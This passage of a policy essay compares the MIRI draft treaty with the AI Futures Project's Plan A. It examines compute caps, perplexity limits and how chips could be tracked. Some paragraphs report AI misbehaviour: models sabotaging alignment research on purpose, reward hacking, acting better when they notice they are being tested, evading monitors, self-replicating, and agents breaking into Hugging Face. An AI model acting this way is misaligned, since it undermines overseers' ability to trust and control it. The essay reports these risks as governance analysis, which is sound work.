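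The power is wider than it looks because Article II presumes that anyone who exceeds the training limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence, even though it defines superintelligence narrowly, as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. A company that secretly used 2 × 10^24 FLOP to train a translation model would fall under that presumption. Members could then lawfully act against it, and only the requirement that their response be proportionate would rule out a missile strike.

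Scher and colleagues ground Article XII in the right of self-defence under Article 51 of the UN Charter. That right concerns armed attack, and training a model is not one in any ordinary sense. Members would accept a broader reading by signing the agreement, but the article would also apply to countries outside the coalition, which would not have accepted that reading.

Scher and colleagues cite precedents including Stuxnet, a computer program that wrecked Iranian uranium centrifuges around 2010, and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. These precedents show that states use force to stop others from acquiring dangerous technology. But the targets on their list, Iran and Iraq, had no nuclear weapons. An American strike on a Chinese data centre, or a Chinese strike on an American one, could start a war between nuclear powers, whatever the two had promised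 about retaliation.

Scher and colleagues would rather write all this into the treaty, though most arms-control treaties leave it unsaid. They reason that a threat deters better when everyone knows what would trigger it, and that written conditions make the power harder to abuse.

### Leaving the agreement, and ending it

The agreement would have no expiry date. A member could leave with 12 months' notice if "extraordinary events" threatened its supreme interests, a common condition in arms-control treaties. During that year it would have to hand over or destroy its large chip clusters and advanced chip-making equipment. After it left, the remaining members could still use force against it if it tried to build superintelligence.

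This would be very hard to impose on a great power, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that it is difficult even with small countries. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and went on building nuclear weapons despite sanctions. Scher and colleagues also describe stronger safeguards that they left out of the draft. The United States and China could install switches that let each permanently shut down the other's clusters, or could put important data centres in third countries that would seize them if either side withdrew.

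None of the articles sets a test for lifting the ban, but Scher and colleagues suggest some conditions in their commentary. Alignment researchers, who try to make AI pursue the goals people intend, would need several years of success and broad agreement that their methods work. Governments would need strong controls on misuse and a globally monitored project that develops AI cautiously. They might also want answers to mass unemployment and the concentration of power. The Council would make the final decision, so either the United States or China could keep the ban in place.

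Scher and colleagues don't expect governments to adopt the whole agreement at once, so they sketch a gradual path as an illustration rather than a recommendation. It begins with a joint declaration by the American and Chinese leaders, including a promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks against targets such as power grids and hospitals. Each side then provides yearly confidential reports on its most consequential systems and advance notice of large training runs. The ban takes effect only after the two have tested inspection methods and negotiated the limits. The last stages are working out how to build superintelligence safely, and building it.

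Gradual adoption fits the history of arms control, but the limit could come too late to stop someone from training a dangerous model, because developers could keep training larger models through all the early stages.

### Plan A: a slowdown to 2040

The AI Futures Project is a nonprofit led by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. It is best known for *AI 2027*, a forecast in which the race between AI companies ends in human extinction or a permanent concentration of power. Plan A, published on 9 July 2026, is also a year-by-year story, but it is meant as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the story, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 if the American and Chinese governments had not stepped in.

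Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that the authors think people cannot prevent superintelligence but can slow it down until the world is ready. Kokotajlo told Semafor, "We're not exactly de-growthers," and the story includes enormous economic growth in the 2030s.

Scott Alexander, a writer who contributed to the text, sets out the deal's first steps in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The United States and China begin by taking joint control of the supply of new chips, which is feasible because only a few companies design chips and a few factories make them. They then track down existing chips and move them into licensed data centres that each side lets the other audit. Alexander reports an estimate that they could find 98.5 percent of these chips. The equipment for monitoring what the chips do would take another year or two to develop.

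The plan assumes that each side will hide what it can. According to *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, a secret project would have about one-thirtieth of the compute that the leading laboratories had before the deal. In one branch of the story, the secret project has around 500,000 H100-equivalents, when the world has about 200 million.

Training continues inside the audited data centres. Both governments set a ceiling on how capable models may be and raise it at the same time and rate. This is the biggest difference from the MIRI draft, which sets a ceiling on compute and keeps it low. A ceiling on capability limits the danger directly, and Scher and colleagues say they would prefer one, but inspectors can't check a model's capability before the model exists.

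Under Plan A, private companies keep building and selling AI. The AI Futures Project wants dozens of them, around the world, to catch up with the leaders, which they can do because the plan makes all AI research public. Other countries follow the rules in exchange for access to the models and a share of the wealth, but have little say. One reader of the AI Futures Project's blog doubted that the companies would survive such a deal. The reader argued that a government that truly believed in superintelligence would not leave it to private companies, and that the US government would have the legal means to take them over.

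In the story, the two governments stop raising the ceiling in the mid-2030s, when it is at about the level of the most brilliant humans. They put huge numbers of models of that ability to work on alignment. The models run in guarded data centres with connections too slow to smuggle out their weights, and other AIs and people watch them, so nobody has to trust them completely. By about 2040, researchers are confident enough in the results to let aligned AIs guard the most dangerous government powers, such as control of nuclear weapons, and superintelligence follows soon after.

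### Ten years or several decades

Both groups want to solve alignment before anyone builds superintelligence, but they disagree about how much AI people should build to solve it. Plan A depends on models as clever as the best human researchers. Scher and colleagues call that kind of approach "an irresponsible gamble". They argue that the first models at that level may not be good enough to solve alignment, and that stronger ones would be more dangerous to use. The models might also have goals of their own and do the work badly on purpose. Plan A's guarded data centres are meant to keep such models from escaping. They would not by themselves show whether the models had done the research honestly, so the plan's early work goes into making the models trustworthy enough to help with the rest.

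Astral Codex Ten also gives reasons a halt should not last too long. Agreements between rivals tend to collapse. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired in 2026 after Russia suspended it, and the United States left the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran within three years. Chips and methods would also keep improving until a small laboratory could train a dangerous model. A secret project running on the missing 1.5 percent of chips might succeed after a decade or more. A long delay would also leave people without AI's help against other dangers, such as engineered pandemics and nuclear war.

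These are good reasons to use the time well, but they count less against the MIRI draft than they may seem to. The draft restricts research in order to slow progress in chips and methods. Its biggest risk is that the agreement collapses, because after 30 years of halted development the world might have made only as much progress on alignment as human researchers could manage alone. But if Plan A collapsed in 2036, the race would restart from models at the level of human geniuses.

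*AI 2040* includes a stricter alternative called Plan S, which would halt frontier AI research worldwide by 2030. Existing data centres and models would keep running, but nobody could train new frontier models or look for better algorithms. Plan S is close in substance to the MIRI agreement. *AI 2040* describes it in much less detail than Plan A and leaves its ending open. In a discussion recorded in the AI Futures Project's post, one author called Plan S "a serious proposal" that "might even be better than Plan A".

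A version of Plan S could go further and dismantle the industry that makes AI chips. That would make it much harder to rebuild computing power, but would make any hidden chips more valuable. Under Plan A, a secret cluster of 100,000 chips falls further behind every year because the legal data centres keep growing. If those data centres stopped growing or disappeared, the same cluster might give its owner a real military advantage.

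Supporters of a longer halt also have to say what people would do with the time. One commenter proposed enhancing human intelligence so that smarter people could work on alignment. Plan S replied that raising the intelligence of whole populations would almost certainly take more than 30 years, and that a small group of enhanced people might build superintelligence sooner.

### Public or restricted research

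MIRI's design would ban the publication of prohibited research, while Plan A would publish everything. A critic in the same discussion argued that this openness could defeat Plan A's purpose, because researchers who share ideas freely may discover how to build superintelligence on modest hardware, which controls on data centres could not prevent. The critic wanted security clearances for researchers and criminal penalties for leaks.

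The AI Futures Project replied that such restrictions would make it harder for the public to judge how dangerous AI is and whether developers' safety claims are true. Another participant pointed out that secrecy would create its own instability, because if only the American and Chinese governments knew of a very efficient method, each could run it in secret and neither could be sure the other was not.

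Plan A tries to slow the search for better methods and relies mainly on additional chips for progress, partly because a secret project can copy a published idea but not a data centre. Still, it has no equivalent of MIRI's ban on sharing ideas, and everyone would learn of any breakthrough. The plan's author said he was open to a stricter version if governments had the will and someone found a way to limit the damage.

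### Who settles a disagreement under Plan A

Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that Plan A avoids the hardest bargaining. The United States and China may both fear losing control of AI and still disagree about who sets the ceiling, who inspects data centres with military links and who gets the gains. Plan A offers China access to American methods and time to catch up. Friedman thinks those are the concessions Washington would be least willing to make, but that Beijing would see a deal that kept the American lead as containment.

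Better monitoring cannot settle such questions. Suppose American officials judge that a new model is below the ceiling and Chinese officials judge that it is above. Even if auditors showed both governments exactly how the model performed in tests, the governments might still disagree about what the results mean. Someone would have to make the final decision, or the governments would need a rule for what happens until they agree.

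The deal in Plan A is meant to need very little goodwill. Alexander calls it "trustless", meaning that each side should gain from it even if the other cheats as much as it can. China is behind, so an enforced tie would suit it, and the United States could slow down without handing China the lead. The deal would be backed by what the AI Futures Project calls "mutually assured compute destruction", after the Cold War idea that neither superpower would start a nuclear war because both would be destroyed. Each side would put the other's computing capacity at risk, so neither could expect to break the deal and keep its chips.

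That is a reasonable answer to cheating. The AI Futures Project puts a secret effort's chance of success at less than 10 percent in the scenario and concludes that cheating would not be worthwhile. But one reader of the project's blog argued that this answer does not fully work even there, because China would gain from the deal just by slowing America down and might as well run a secret project too.

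It is weaker as an answer to Friedman, because the dispute over the ceiling involves no cheating. Both sides could be following the deal as they understand it. A threat to destroy data centres is far too drastic for a disagreement about test results, and carrying it out would end the agreement it was meant to protect.

The MIRI draft answers most of Friedman's questions on paper. The Council sets the limits, American and Chinese inspectors approve each medium-sized training run, and the old rules stay in force when the two powers cannot agree. That last rule would settle the dispute over the ceiling by leaving it where it was, and Plan A could easily adopt the rule. The rule would help less when one side accuses the other of a violation, because the accused could veto both the inspection and the verdict. But a five-day deadline for an explanation would at least give the two governments time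 to find an innocent cause before either considered force.

| | MIRI agreement | Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The United States and China by consensus, with a technical body that either can overrule | The United States and China jointly; other countries have little say |
| What it forbids | New training above 10^24 FLOP, unmonitored clusters above 16 H100-equivalents, and research towards superintelligence | Models above a ceiling that both governments raise together. Plan S would forbid all new frontier training |
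| What happens to a violator | Demands for explanation, then sanctions, then sabotage or military strikes by any member | Loss of the deal, with each side's computing capacity at risk |
| When it ends | When the Council agrees that superintelligence is safe to build, possibly after decades | Around 2040, if alignment research succeeds. Plan S leaves the end open |

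## Whether limiting computing power limits what AI can do

MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP can hold AI back only if developers cannot get much more out of that amount of compute in later years than they can now. So far, algorithmic progress has always let them get much more out of the same compute over time.

### How quickly a fixed limit wears out

Suppose a capability takes C₀ FLOP of training today and methods improve by a factor of g each year. After t years, the same capability takes

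C₀ / g^t FLOP.

Estimates of g run from 3 to 60, according to Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, which asks how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI even if they later wanted to. Barnett also helped to write MIRI's draft. Take a model that needs 10^26 FLOP today. A developer could train its equal with 10^24 FLOP once methods had improved a hundredfold, which takes

t = log 100 / log g years.

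That is about 4.2 years if g is 3 and about 1.1 years if g is 60.

Small clusters could match today's 10^26-FLOP model soon afterwards. The draft leaves groups of up to 16 H100s unmonitored, and such a group can perform about 5 × 10^23 FLOP in a year. With a year's work, it could match that model after about 4.8 years at the slow rate, or 1.3 years at the fast rate. An authority could respond by dividing the limit by g every year. But even if g is 3, a limit that starts at 10^24 FLOP would fall to 10^22 within 4.2 years, and the draft lets anyone train below that level without permission.

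The formula makes the simplifying assumptions that progress is steady and that a method saves as much compute in a small training run as in a huge one.

### Why the estimates differ so much

Researchers can't observe g directly, so they infer it from models of different dates. One way is to estimate how much less compute a newer published model needed to match an older one. The figure of 3 comes from a 2024 study of this kind by Anson Ho and colleagues, based on how well language models predict text.

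Another way is to recreate past progress in an experiment. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, took a published recipe for building a model and a public collection of training text from 2019 to 2025. They trained small models on different combinations of recipe and text, then compared their scores on ten fairly easy tests. Better data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, and better models cut it by a factor of 3.7. If the two gains multiply, the total reduction is about 44-fold in six years, or a g of only 1.9.

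This is below the bottom of Barnett's range, but Patel and Han's largest runs used 10^19 FLOP, ten million times less than 10^26. They also left out post-training, where developers have made much of their recent progress. Epoch AI's *ai capabilities progress has sped up* shows that the best score on a broad index of AI capability began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024. That was roughly when developers turned to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and to reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers or actions. An estimate that includes gains from post-training will be higher than one based on pre-training alone.

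Estimates are also higher if they include catching up, which takes followers far fewer resources than the original advance took the leaders. The rate of catching up is probably more relevant to a cap, because someone who broke the rules would often be trying to match an existing model and could train their own on the outputs of published models.

### Leading models trained with less than 10^26 FLOP

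Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and many took far less. Some of these advanced the frontier of capability, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on disclosures by Anthropic co-founders Sam McCandlish and Jared Kaplan. Kaplan expects that a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without any single training run above 10^26 FLOP, even if it did not limit its own pace.

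A cap set at 10^26 FLOP might therefore slow the leading developers very little. MIRI's limit is a hundred times lower, at 10^24 FLOP, but it too would stop being effective sooner. If a frontier model takes 3 × 10^25 FLOP to train, developers could train an equally capable one within MIRI's limit after about three years at the slow rate, or ten months at the fast one.

The disclosure problem may be worse for Plan A, which would publish all AI research. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a comment on the forum LessWrong, suggested that unmonitored clusters might soon be big enough to use what Plan A publishes. Another commenter concluded that secret projects would be easier than the plan assumes and that the slowdown could not last as long. Vladimir Nesov replied to backslashN that "most" models need not include the strongest. Nesov guessed that Anthropic's Fable 5.0 took about 3 × 10^26 FLOP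 and that newer methods would cut this to a third, so matching it would still take 10^26 FLOP.

Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because developers need it for experiments, generating training data and reinforcement learning. This is the best defense of compute limits. A limit on the size of a single training run would not restrict that other work, but a limit on the total supply of chips would also slow the search for better methods. MIRI's draft and Plan A both include controls on the chip supply, so neither depends on the training limit alone.

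### Small sites, longer thinking and new methods

A developer can also get around the limit by spreading one training run over many places. In ordinary training, thousands of chips exchange corrections to the weights after every step, which requires very fast connections. Newer methods let separate groups of chips work alone for many steps and exchange results only occasionally, so they may be able to use much slower connections. If coordination took no extra time, 24 groups of 16 H100 chips could reach 10^24 FLOP in a month, while one group would need two years.

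The draft would treat linked groups as a single cluster, but inspectors would first have to discover the link. Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters. This might help because the simplest methods require each group to hold a whole copy of the model. Governments could also lower the permitted size of a cluster, ask internet providers to look for suspicious traffic, or leave the search to intelligence agencies. Each step brings more people under observation, and a skilled developer might disguise the traffic.

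Longer inference raises a different problem because it improves a model's results without new training. An owner can let a reasoning model compute for hours on one question, or run many copies and keep the best answer. Whether this defeats a cap depends on how much computing power it takes to reach dangerous capabilities this way. Monitors would already be watching very large clusters, but if a small cluster were enough, they would have to supervise the use of models as well as their training.

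Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models, alone reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.2. That equals nearly two years of ordinary progress if the compute needed falls threefold each year. An authority could prepare for a steady decline by lowering its limit on a schedule, but it might get no warning of another jump like the transformer. These figures all apply to deep learning, the method of training large neural networks. A different approach might need far less compute and make the limits irrelevant.

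### Models that nobody can prove deleted

A training cap comes too late to prevent a catastrophically dangerous model that already exists. Barnett counts a model as dangerous if it could do great harm itself, if it could do enough AI research to produce a model that could, or if someone could modify it to do either.

Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but a cluster of a few chips can run it. The weights of the largest open models, which anyone can download, take up around one terabyte. The largest cluster that MIRI's draft leaves unmonitored, sixteen H100s, has about 1.3 terabytes of memory, so it could hold one of these models.

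A developer ordered to delete a model could delete every copy and still have no way to prove it to a rival government. Training puts many copies of the weights on different chips, and developers save intermediate versions as they go. Even perfect records of the training run might not be enough, because someone could extract the weights by measuring the physical behaviour of the chips, and the developer would be in the best position to do that. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem.

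A model that could obtain computers and copy itself without human help would be even harder to stop. Barnett cites a report from RAND, an American research organisation, on extreme measures such as shutting down the global internet or setting off high-altitude electromagnetic pulses to disrupt electronics on the ground. These measures might still fail because some data centres are shielded.

Barnett lists 15 ways governments could lose the option of restraining AI and rates how reversible each is. The table gives the seven that matter most for a compute limit.

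| What happens | Can governments reverse it? | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| They lose track of existing chips | With difficulty | Someone can train a dangerous model unobserved |
| Distributed training improves | With difficulty | Small sites can train a dangerous model |
| Algorithms keep improving | Almost impossible | A dangerous model takes less compute |
| New paradigms or longer inference | Almost impossible | Training limits stop tracking capability |
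| Research restrictions fail | With difficulty | All three kinds of technical progress continue |
| Someone trains a dangerous model | Almost impossible | Governments have to control inference |
| Someone releases a dangerous model | Almost impossible | Anyone with a small cluster may run it |

Barnett rates five of the 15 as almost impossible to reverse, and all five involve knowledge or software. Governments can settle a dispute over inspections and, with difficulty, collect chips, but they cannot make people forget a method. Barnett concludes that governments should act early, since no one can recognise the point of no return in advance. That is a reasonable argument for cheap preparations, such as tracking chips, but a weaker one for starting a costly cap on any particular date, because nobody can tell how much risk another year adds without knowing where that point is.

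### Why MIRI would restrict research

AI improves through more compute and better methods, and Scher and colleagues conclude that limiting only compute would still let it improve through better methods. The numbers support this conclusion, especially for a halt that might last decades. If the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of three each year (g = 3), it would fall by a factor of about 200 trillion in 30 years. It would surely reach some floor before then, but nobody knows where. If restrictions on research reduced g to 1.3, a model that needs 10^26 FLOP today would take about 17.5 years to come within a limit of 10^24. Governments could leave research alone for a slowdown of a few months, but Barnett thinks they would probably need some restrictions on it for anything longer.

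The effect depends on what the restrictions cover. MIRI's draft concentrates on training methods, distributed training and chips, whereas Patel and Han found that better data had contributed about three times as much as better models. Someone with no intention of advancing AI might assemble a cleaner collection of scientific text that could make every later training run cheaper, and no one could withdraw it once it was public. The draft's wording is broad enough to cover data, but officials would then have to regulate a lot of ordinary work collecting and organizing text.

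Restrictions on researchers would also be less effective if AI could do the same research. According to MIRI, only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance the frontier, few enough for governments to keep track of. Checking that they have stopped is a separate difficulty. But if AI could do their work, the number of human experts would no longer limit the pace of research. Anyone with a capable model could look for better methods by running it, without training anything.

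In August 2025, Scher and colleagues wrote that existing models did not obviously seem capable of substantially advancing the creation of superintelligence just by being used, so they did not propose restricting inference. That assumption looks much less safe now. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November 2026, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, writes that AI has made meaningful contributions to the design of its newest models. Pachocki saw OpenAI's models suddenly start to solve long-standing problems in mathematics, and he thinks a similarly sudden series of advances in pre-training is conceivable as soon as 2027. OpenAI aims to have a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028, according to TNW's *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*.

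A shortage of chips might still hold such researchers back. Deep learning depends on experiments more than mathematics does, and an AI testing a new training method at scale would need a large cluster. But Pachocki also notes that people in the field have repeatedly missed simple insights for years, and a capable model might find some of those with little computing power. A cap that began before models could do this work would have a much better chance of working than one that began afterwards.

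### Compute as a filter and as a cap

Experts were arguing about compute thresholds before anyone drafted these agreements. In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), Sara Hooker, then at the AI company Cohere, argued that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, because newer small models often outperform older large ones and developers can make a model much more capable after the main training run. A few months earlier, Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler had defended thresholds in *Training Compute Thresholds*, but only as a first filter. They argued that a regulator can estimate compute before training starts and use it to pick out models that deserve a closer look, but should then base its requirements on the model itself.

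California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act use compute in this way. Both set 10^26 FLOP as the threshold at which a model counts as a frontier model and safety duties apply. Events have since borne out Hooker's warning. IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, another Chinese report, quotes McCandlish as saying that this threshold could miss capable models and had left an incident involving Hugging Face outside the rules. In that incident, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Since June 2026, Anthropic has asked for a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, which it expects to affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals.

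If regulators use a compute threshold only as a filter to choose which models to examine, they can lower it when it misses a dangerous model and examine that model the following year. A cap has less room for error, because a dangerous model trained below the limit already exists by the time anyone notices, and nobody can prove that every copy has been deleted. Heim and Koessler's defence of thresholds as a filter therefore lends little support to a compute cap.

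Defenders of a cap make a stronger case when they argue that a low limit gains time and ask how much. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) proposes working out an "enforcement breaking point" for each policy, the amount of compute below which the policy stops working. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that as the compute needed for a violation falls, governments' search for hidden sites would fail first, while they could still track new chips and control known data centres. On this view a cap fails in stages, and its designers could estimate beforehand which part will fail and roughly when.

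### Perplexity as a yardstick

If compute is a poor measure of capability, governments or companies could limit something closer to capability itself. OpenAI proposed one such measure in November 2026. Perplexity expresses how badly a model predicts text that it has not seen before. Developers usually report its logarithm, also called the loss:

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × Σ log p(i)

Here N is the number of text fragments in the test, and p(i) is the probability the model gave to the fragment that came next. Lower scores mean better predictions. A model that gave every correct fragment a probability of one half would have a log-perplexity of 0.69 with natural logarithms, and a perplexity of 2, as if it were always choosing between two equally likely fragments.

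On OpenAI's internal code, log-perplexity fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4. The breakthroughs in mathematics began at about 0.76, and OpenAI expects further transformative abilities, which it cannot name in advance, at 0.68 to 0.70. Pachocki wants developers to agree on a limit and not cross it until they can monitor AI better. They now rely heavily on reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers, but this method is becoming less reliable. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead the company, endorsed using perplexity "alongside other evaluations" in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Nobody has proposed a figure or date for the first limit, as PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* noted.

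A limit on perplexity avoids the main weakness of a compute cap. Better algorithms let a developer reach a score of 0.76 with less compute, but the score is still 0.76, so they don't weaken the limit in the same way. The score also improves gradually during pre-training, so a developer could stop on reaching the limit.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed OpenAI's figures, published Anthropic's own and raised three objections to using the measure as a limit. The first is that the score ignores reinforcement learning (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). The models in the table show how much that can matter. The capability scores come from Anthropic's internal version of Epoch AI's index, and 机器之心 reported the figures.

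| OpenAI model | Log-perplexity | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was much more capable. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had the same log-perplexity, but their capability scores rose from 130 to 140.5. The blogger thezvi observed in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 barely differed on OpenAI's measure, although they came out almost three years apart. Pachocki had already conceded that perplexity doesn't capture advances outside pre-training.

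Kaplan's second objection is that a developer could easily make a model's score understate its abilities. Changing how training winds down, or training partly for some other goal, might raise the log-perplexity without weakening the finished product. Customers don't buy a model for its log-perplexity, so the worse score wouldn't hurt sales. To lower a model's score on a test of useful abilities, the developer would have to either sell a worse model or lie about it.

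*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example of how a company could get around a perplexity limit. A model that never used the letter Z could still be extremely capable, but it would have infinite perplexity because it gives zero probability to text that does occur. Auditors would notice this. They would have more trouble with a company that changed how it divides text into fragments, or trained its model to predict several fragments at once, because a company might make either change simply to improve its model.

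The third objection is that a limit could make AI less safe. If it stopped developers from improving pre-training, they would put more effort into reinforcement learning on smaller models, which Kaplan thinks is more dangerous. Anthropic trains its models on thousands of reinforcement-learning tasks, and a mistake in the reward for just one can teach a model to cheat to get the reward. In Anthropic's automated tests, scores for bad behaviour fell as the underlying model got bigger, from 3.19 for the small Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for the large Fable 5.2.

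That evidence is thin. It covers four models from one company, and Fable 5.2 was also the best at recognising that it was being tested, which may be why it behaved better. Kaplan concedes this, as well as OpenAI's opposite worry that stronger pre-trained models can do more reasoning without writing it down.

Larsen and colleagues, who work with the AI Futures Project, consider a perplexity limit incomplete but not harmful, and would support one if a reasonable outsider judged compliance. They doubt that it would last, because post-training today's models might be enough to produce a superhuman AI researcher, which could find ways to build smarter systems despite the limit. They also expect unused discoveries to accumulate under the limit. If it ended, or someone stole the discoveries, AI could advance very quickly for a while. The same would happen under a compute cap without research restrictions.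 They argue that the delay is still worthwhile unless the later burst does more harm than the extra time does good, and that governments could lift the limit gradually.

### Measuring several things at once

Kaplan would keep perplexity as an early warning and add scores on broad tests after all training is finished, tests of whether a model can evade its monitors, and measures of how much AI speeds up AI research. Kaplan also suggests waiting a number of days before using a new model for such research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* adds measures of how well people oversee the company's AI agents and how the company divides its compute between different kinds of work. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, likewise argues that AI's share of the development work and people's ability to monitor it deserve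 at least as much attention as the usual performance scores.

These measures are closer to the actual danger, since a model that can automate AI research threatens a cap however little compute it took to train, but they are harder to obtain. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, reports in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) that abilities relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR had unusual access to Anthropic. It could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers.

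An international authority would face the same difficulty on a larger scale. To measure the perplexity of a rival's models or check its use of AI in research, American or Chinese officials would need access to its unreleased models and records, which are among its most valuable secrets. Compute is a weaker indicator of what a model can do, but officials can estimate it without seeing the model. A secret project would not submit its models for testing, so inspectors would have to start by finding its chips.

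## Whether violations could be detected

A secret project needs chips, so Koopmanschap and Barten start from the principle that an agreement holds only if every collection of chips large enough to break it is under control. An inspectorate therefore has to track new chips into monitored sites, find the chips that people already own, and make sure nobody misuses the chips in monitored sites.

All three methods get harder or more expensive as the compute needed for a violation falls, and each stops working below a different amount. For example, satellites that can spot a data centre with 10,000 chips but not a room with 100 stop being useful once 100 chips are enough for a violation. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for AI agreements and found that most of the detail concerns chips at known sites, with less on tracking new chips and finding hidden ones. They consider only what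 is technically possible, not legal and commercial resistance or how the United States and China would check each other's work.

### Following new chips from the factory

New chips are the easiest to track because few companies can make them. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. TSMC in Taiwan makes around 90 percent of the most advanced processors, according to Scher and colleagues, and dominates the packaging step that joins a processor to its memory. Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make the fast memory that AI chips need.

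Inspectors would register each chip at the factory and follow it through testing, packaging and assembly to the data centre where its owner installs it. AI chips have special circuits for multiplying matrices and unusually large amounts of fast memory, so inspectors could tell them from phone chips and leave the rest of the industry mostly alone. The 1987 treaty that banned American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles is a precedent. For 13 years, inspectors could wait outside former missile plants and weigh, or sometimes X-ray, any vehicle big enough to carry a missile.

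Nobody runs such a system for chips today. Koopmanschap and Barten still think it would work with present technology, partly because it has a crude fallback, which is to stop any factory whose output inspectors cannot track. But the system depends on access, especially in China, which is building its own supply chain. Secret factories are a smaller worry because a plant that can make frontier AI chips is too large and complex to build unnoticed. Even if simpler plants became good enough to make these chips, they would be easier to spot than the data centres they supplied.

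### Chips already sold

Chips that have left the factory are harder to account for. Koopmanschap and Barten use figures from Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. It attributed about 1.1 million of the other 4.5 million to China without naming an owner. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could also trace many of the 4.5 million, leaving about a million unaccounted for. Epoch AI has located the sites of only 15 percent of the chips, although it looked only for large facilities.

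Governments could detect clusters better than a research group working from public sources. Scher and colleagues propose legally requiring owners to report their clusters and checking the reports against the sales records of chip and server makers. Foreign inspectors would spot-check the same records. Governments might also buy chips from owners, including repairable broken chips, and pose as buyers to catch illegal sellers.

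The paper estimates that clusters of more than 10,000 H100-equivalents would be monitored on the first day, those above 1,000 by the tenth day and those above 100 by the hundredth. It allows two years for the smallest, between 16 and 100. But its draft treaty gives governments 120 days to register every cluster above 16, so by the paper's own estimate many countries would miss the deadline without trying to cheat.

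Smuggling can hide chips from regulators. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that smugglers had probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. In March 2026, American prosecutors charged a senior vice president of the server maker Super Micro and two other men with conspiring to get around US export controls. According to the indictment, as reported in WTOP's *3 men are charged with conspiring to smuggle US artificial intelligence* (2026), a Southeast Asian company ordered $2.5 billion worth of servers, and at least $510 million worth went on to China. The FBI says the men forged documents and set up fake equipment for auditors to count.

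At MIRI's 2025 price of about $31,000 per H100, $510 million would buy about 16,000 chips, or fewer if the rest of each server made up much of the cost. That is up to a thousand times as many as the draft would let an owner keep unmonitored. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) describes similar methods across five prosecutions, including the use of apparently legitimate companies and relabelled goods. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026) reports another route found by a CBS News investigation, in which some US-based companies with Chinese owners obtained advanced chips and then leased or sold them to companies in Southeast Asia.

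These cases are only a partial guide to how a treaty would work, because the smugglers were evading American law, which China had no duty to help enforce. Under a treaty, China would have to find and declare the same chips. But a government planning a secret project could start with chips already missing from the seller's records. If the charges about the fake equipment are true, inspectors would also have to test the machines they count.

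### Keeping chips in known sites

Distributed training may let many small data centres, some of which would be hard to spot, work as one large one. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, therefore put more trust in tracking chips than in looking for data centres. Inspectors would locate each chip once and then make sure it stays there.

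Inspectors could monitor a data centre today with ordinary methods. They would visit, count the chips, install cameras and come back to check. The IAEA already has more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and 23,000 seals at nuclear sites. The difficulty is getting permission, since the owner would have to let foreign officials into a building full of commercial or military secrets.

A chip could also report its own location, which would require fewer visits. Servers in known places would send the chip a message and time the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within a thousandth of a second must be within 150 kilometres of the server. The chip would sign its reply with a secret key, and anyone who extracted the key could fake the location. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that a version able to withstand a capable government would take two to five more years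 to develop, though weaker versions might be ready in months.

### Telling training from inference

MIRI's draft would let owners keep running existing models, so many chips at monitored sites would be in use. Inspectors would have to find out whether any of those chips were training a new model.

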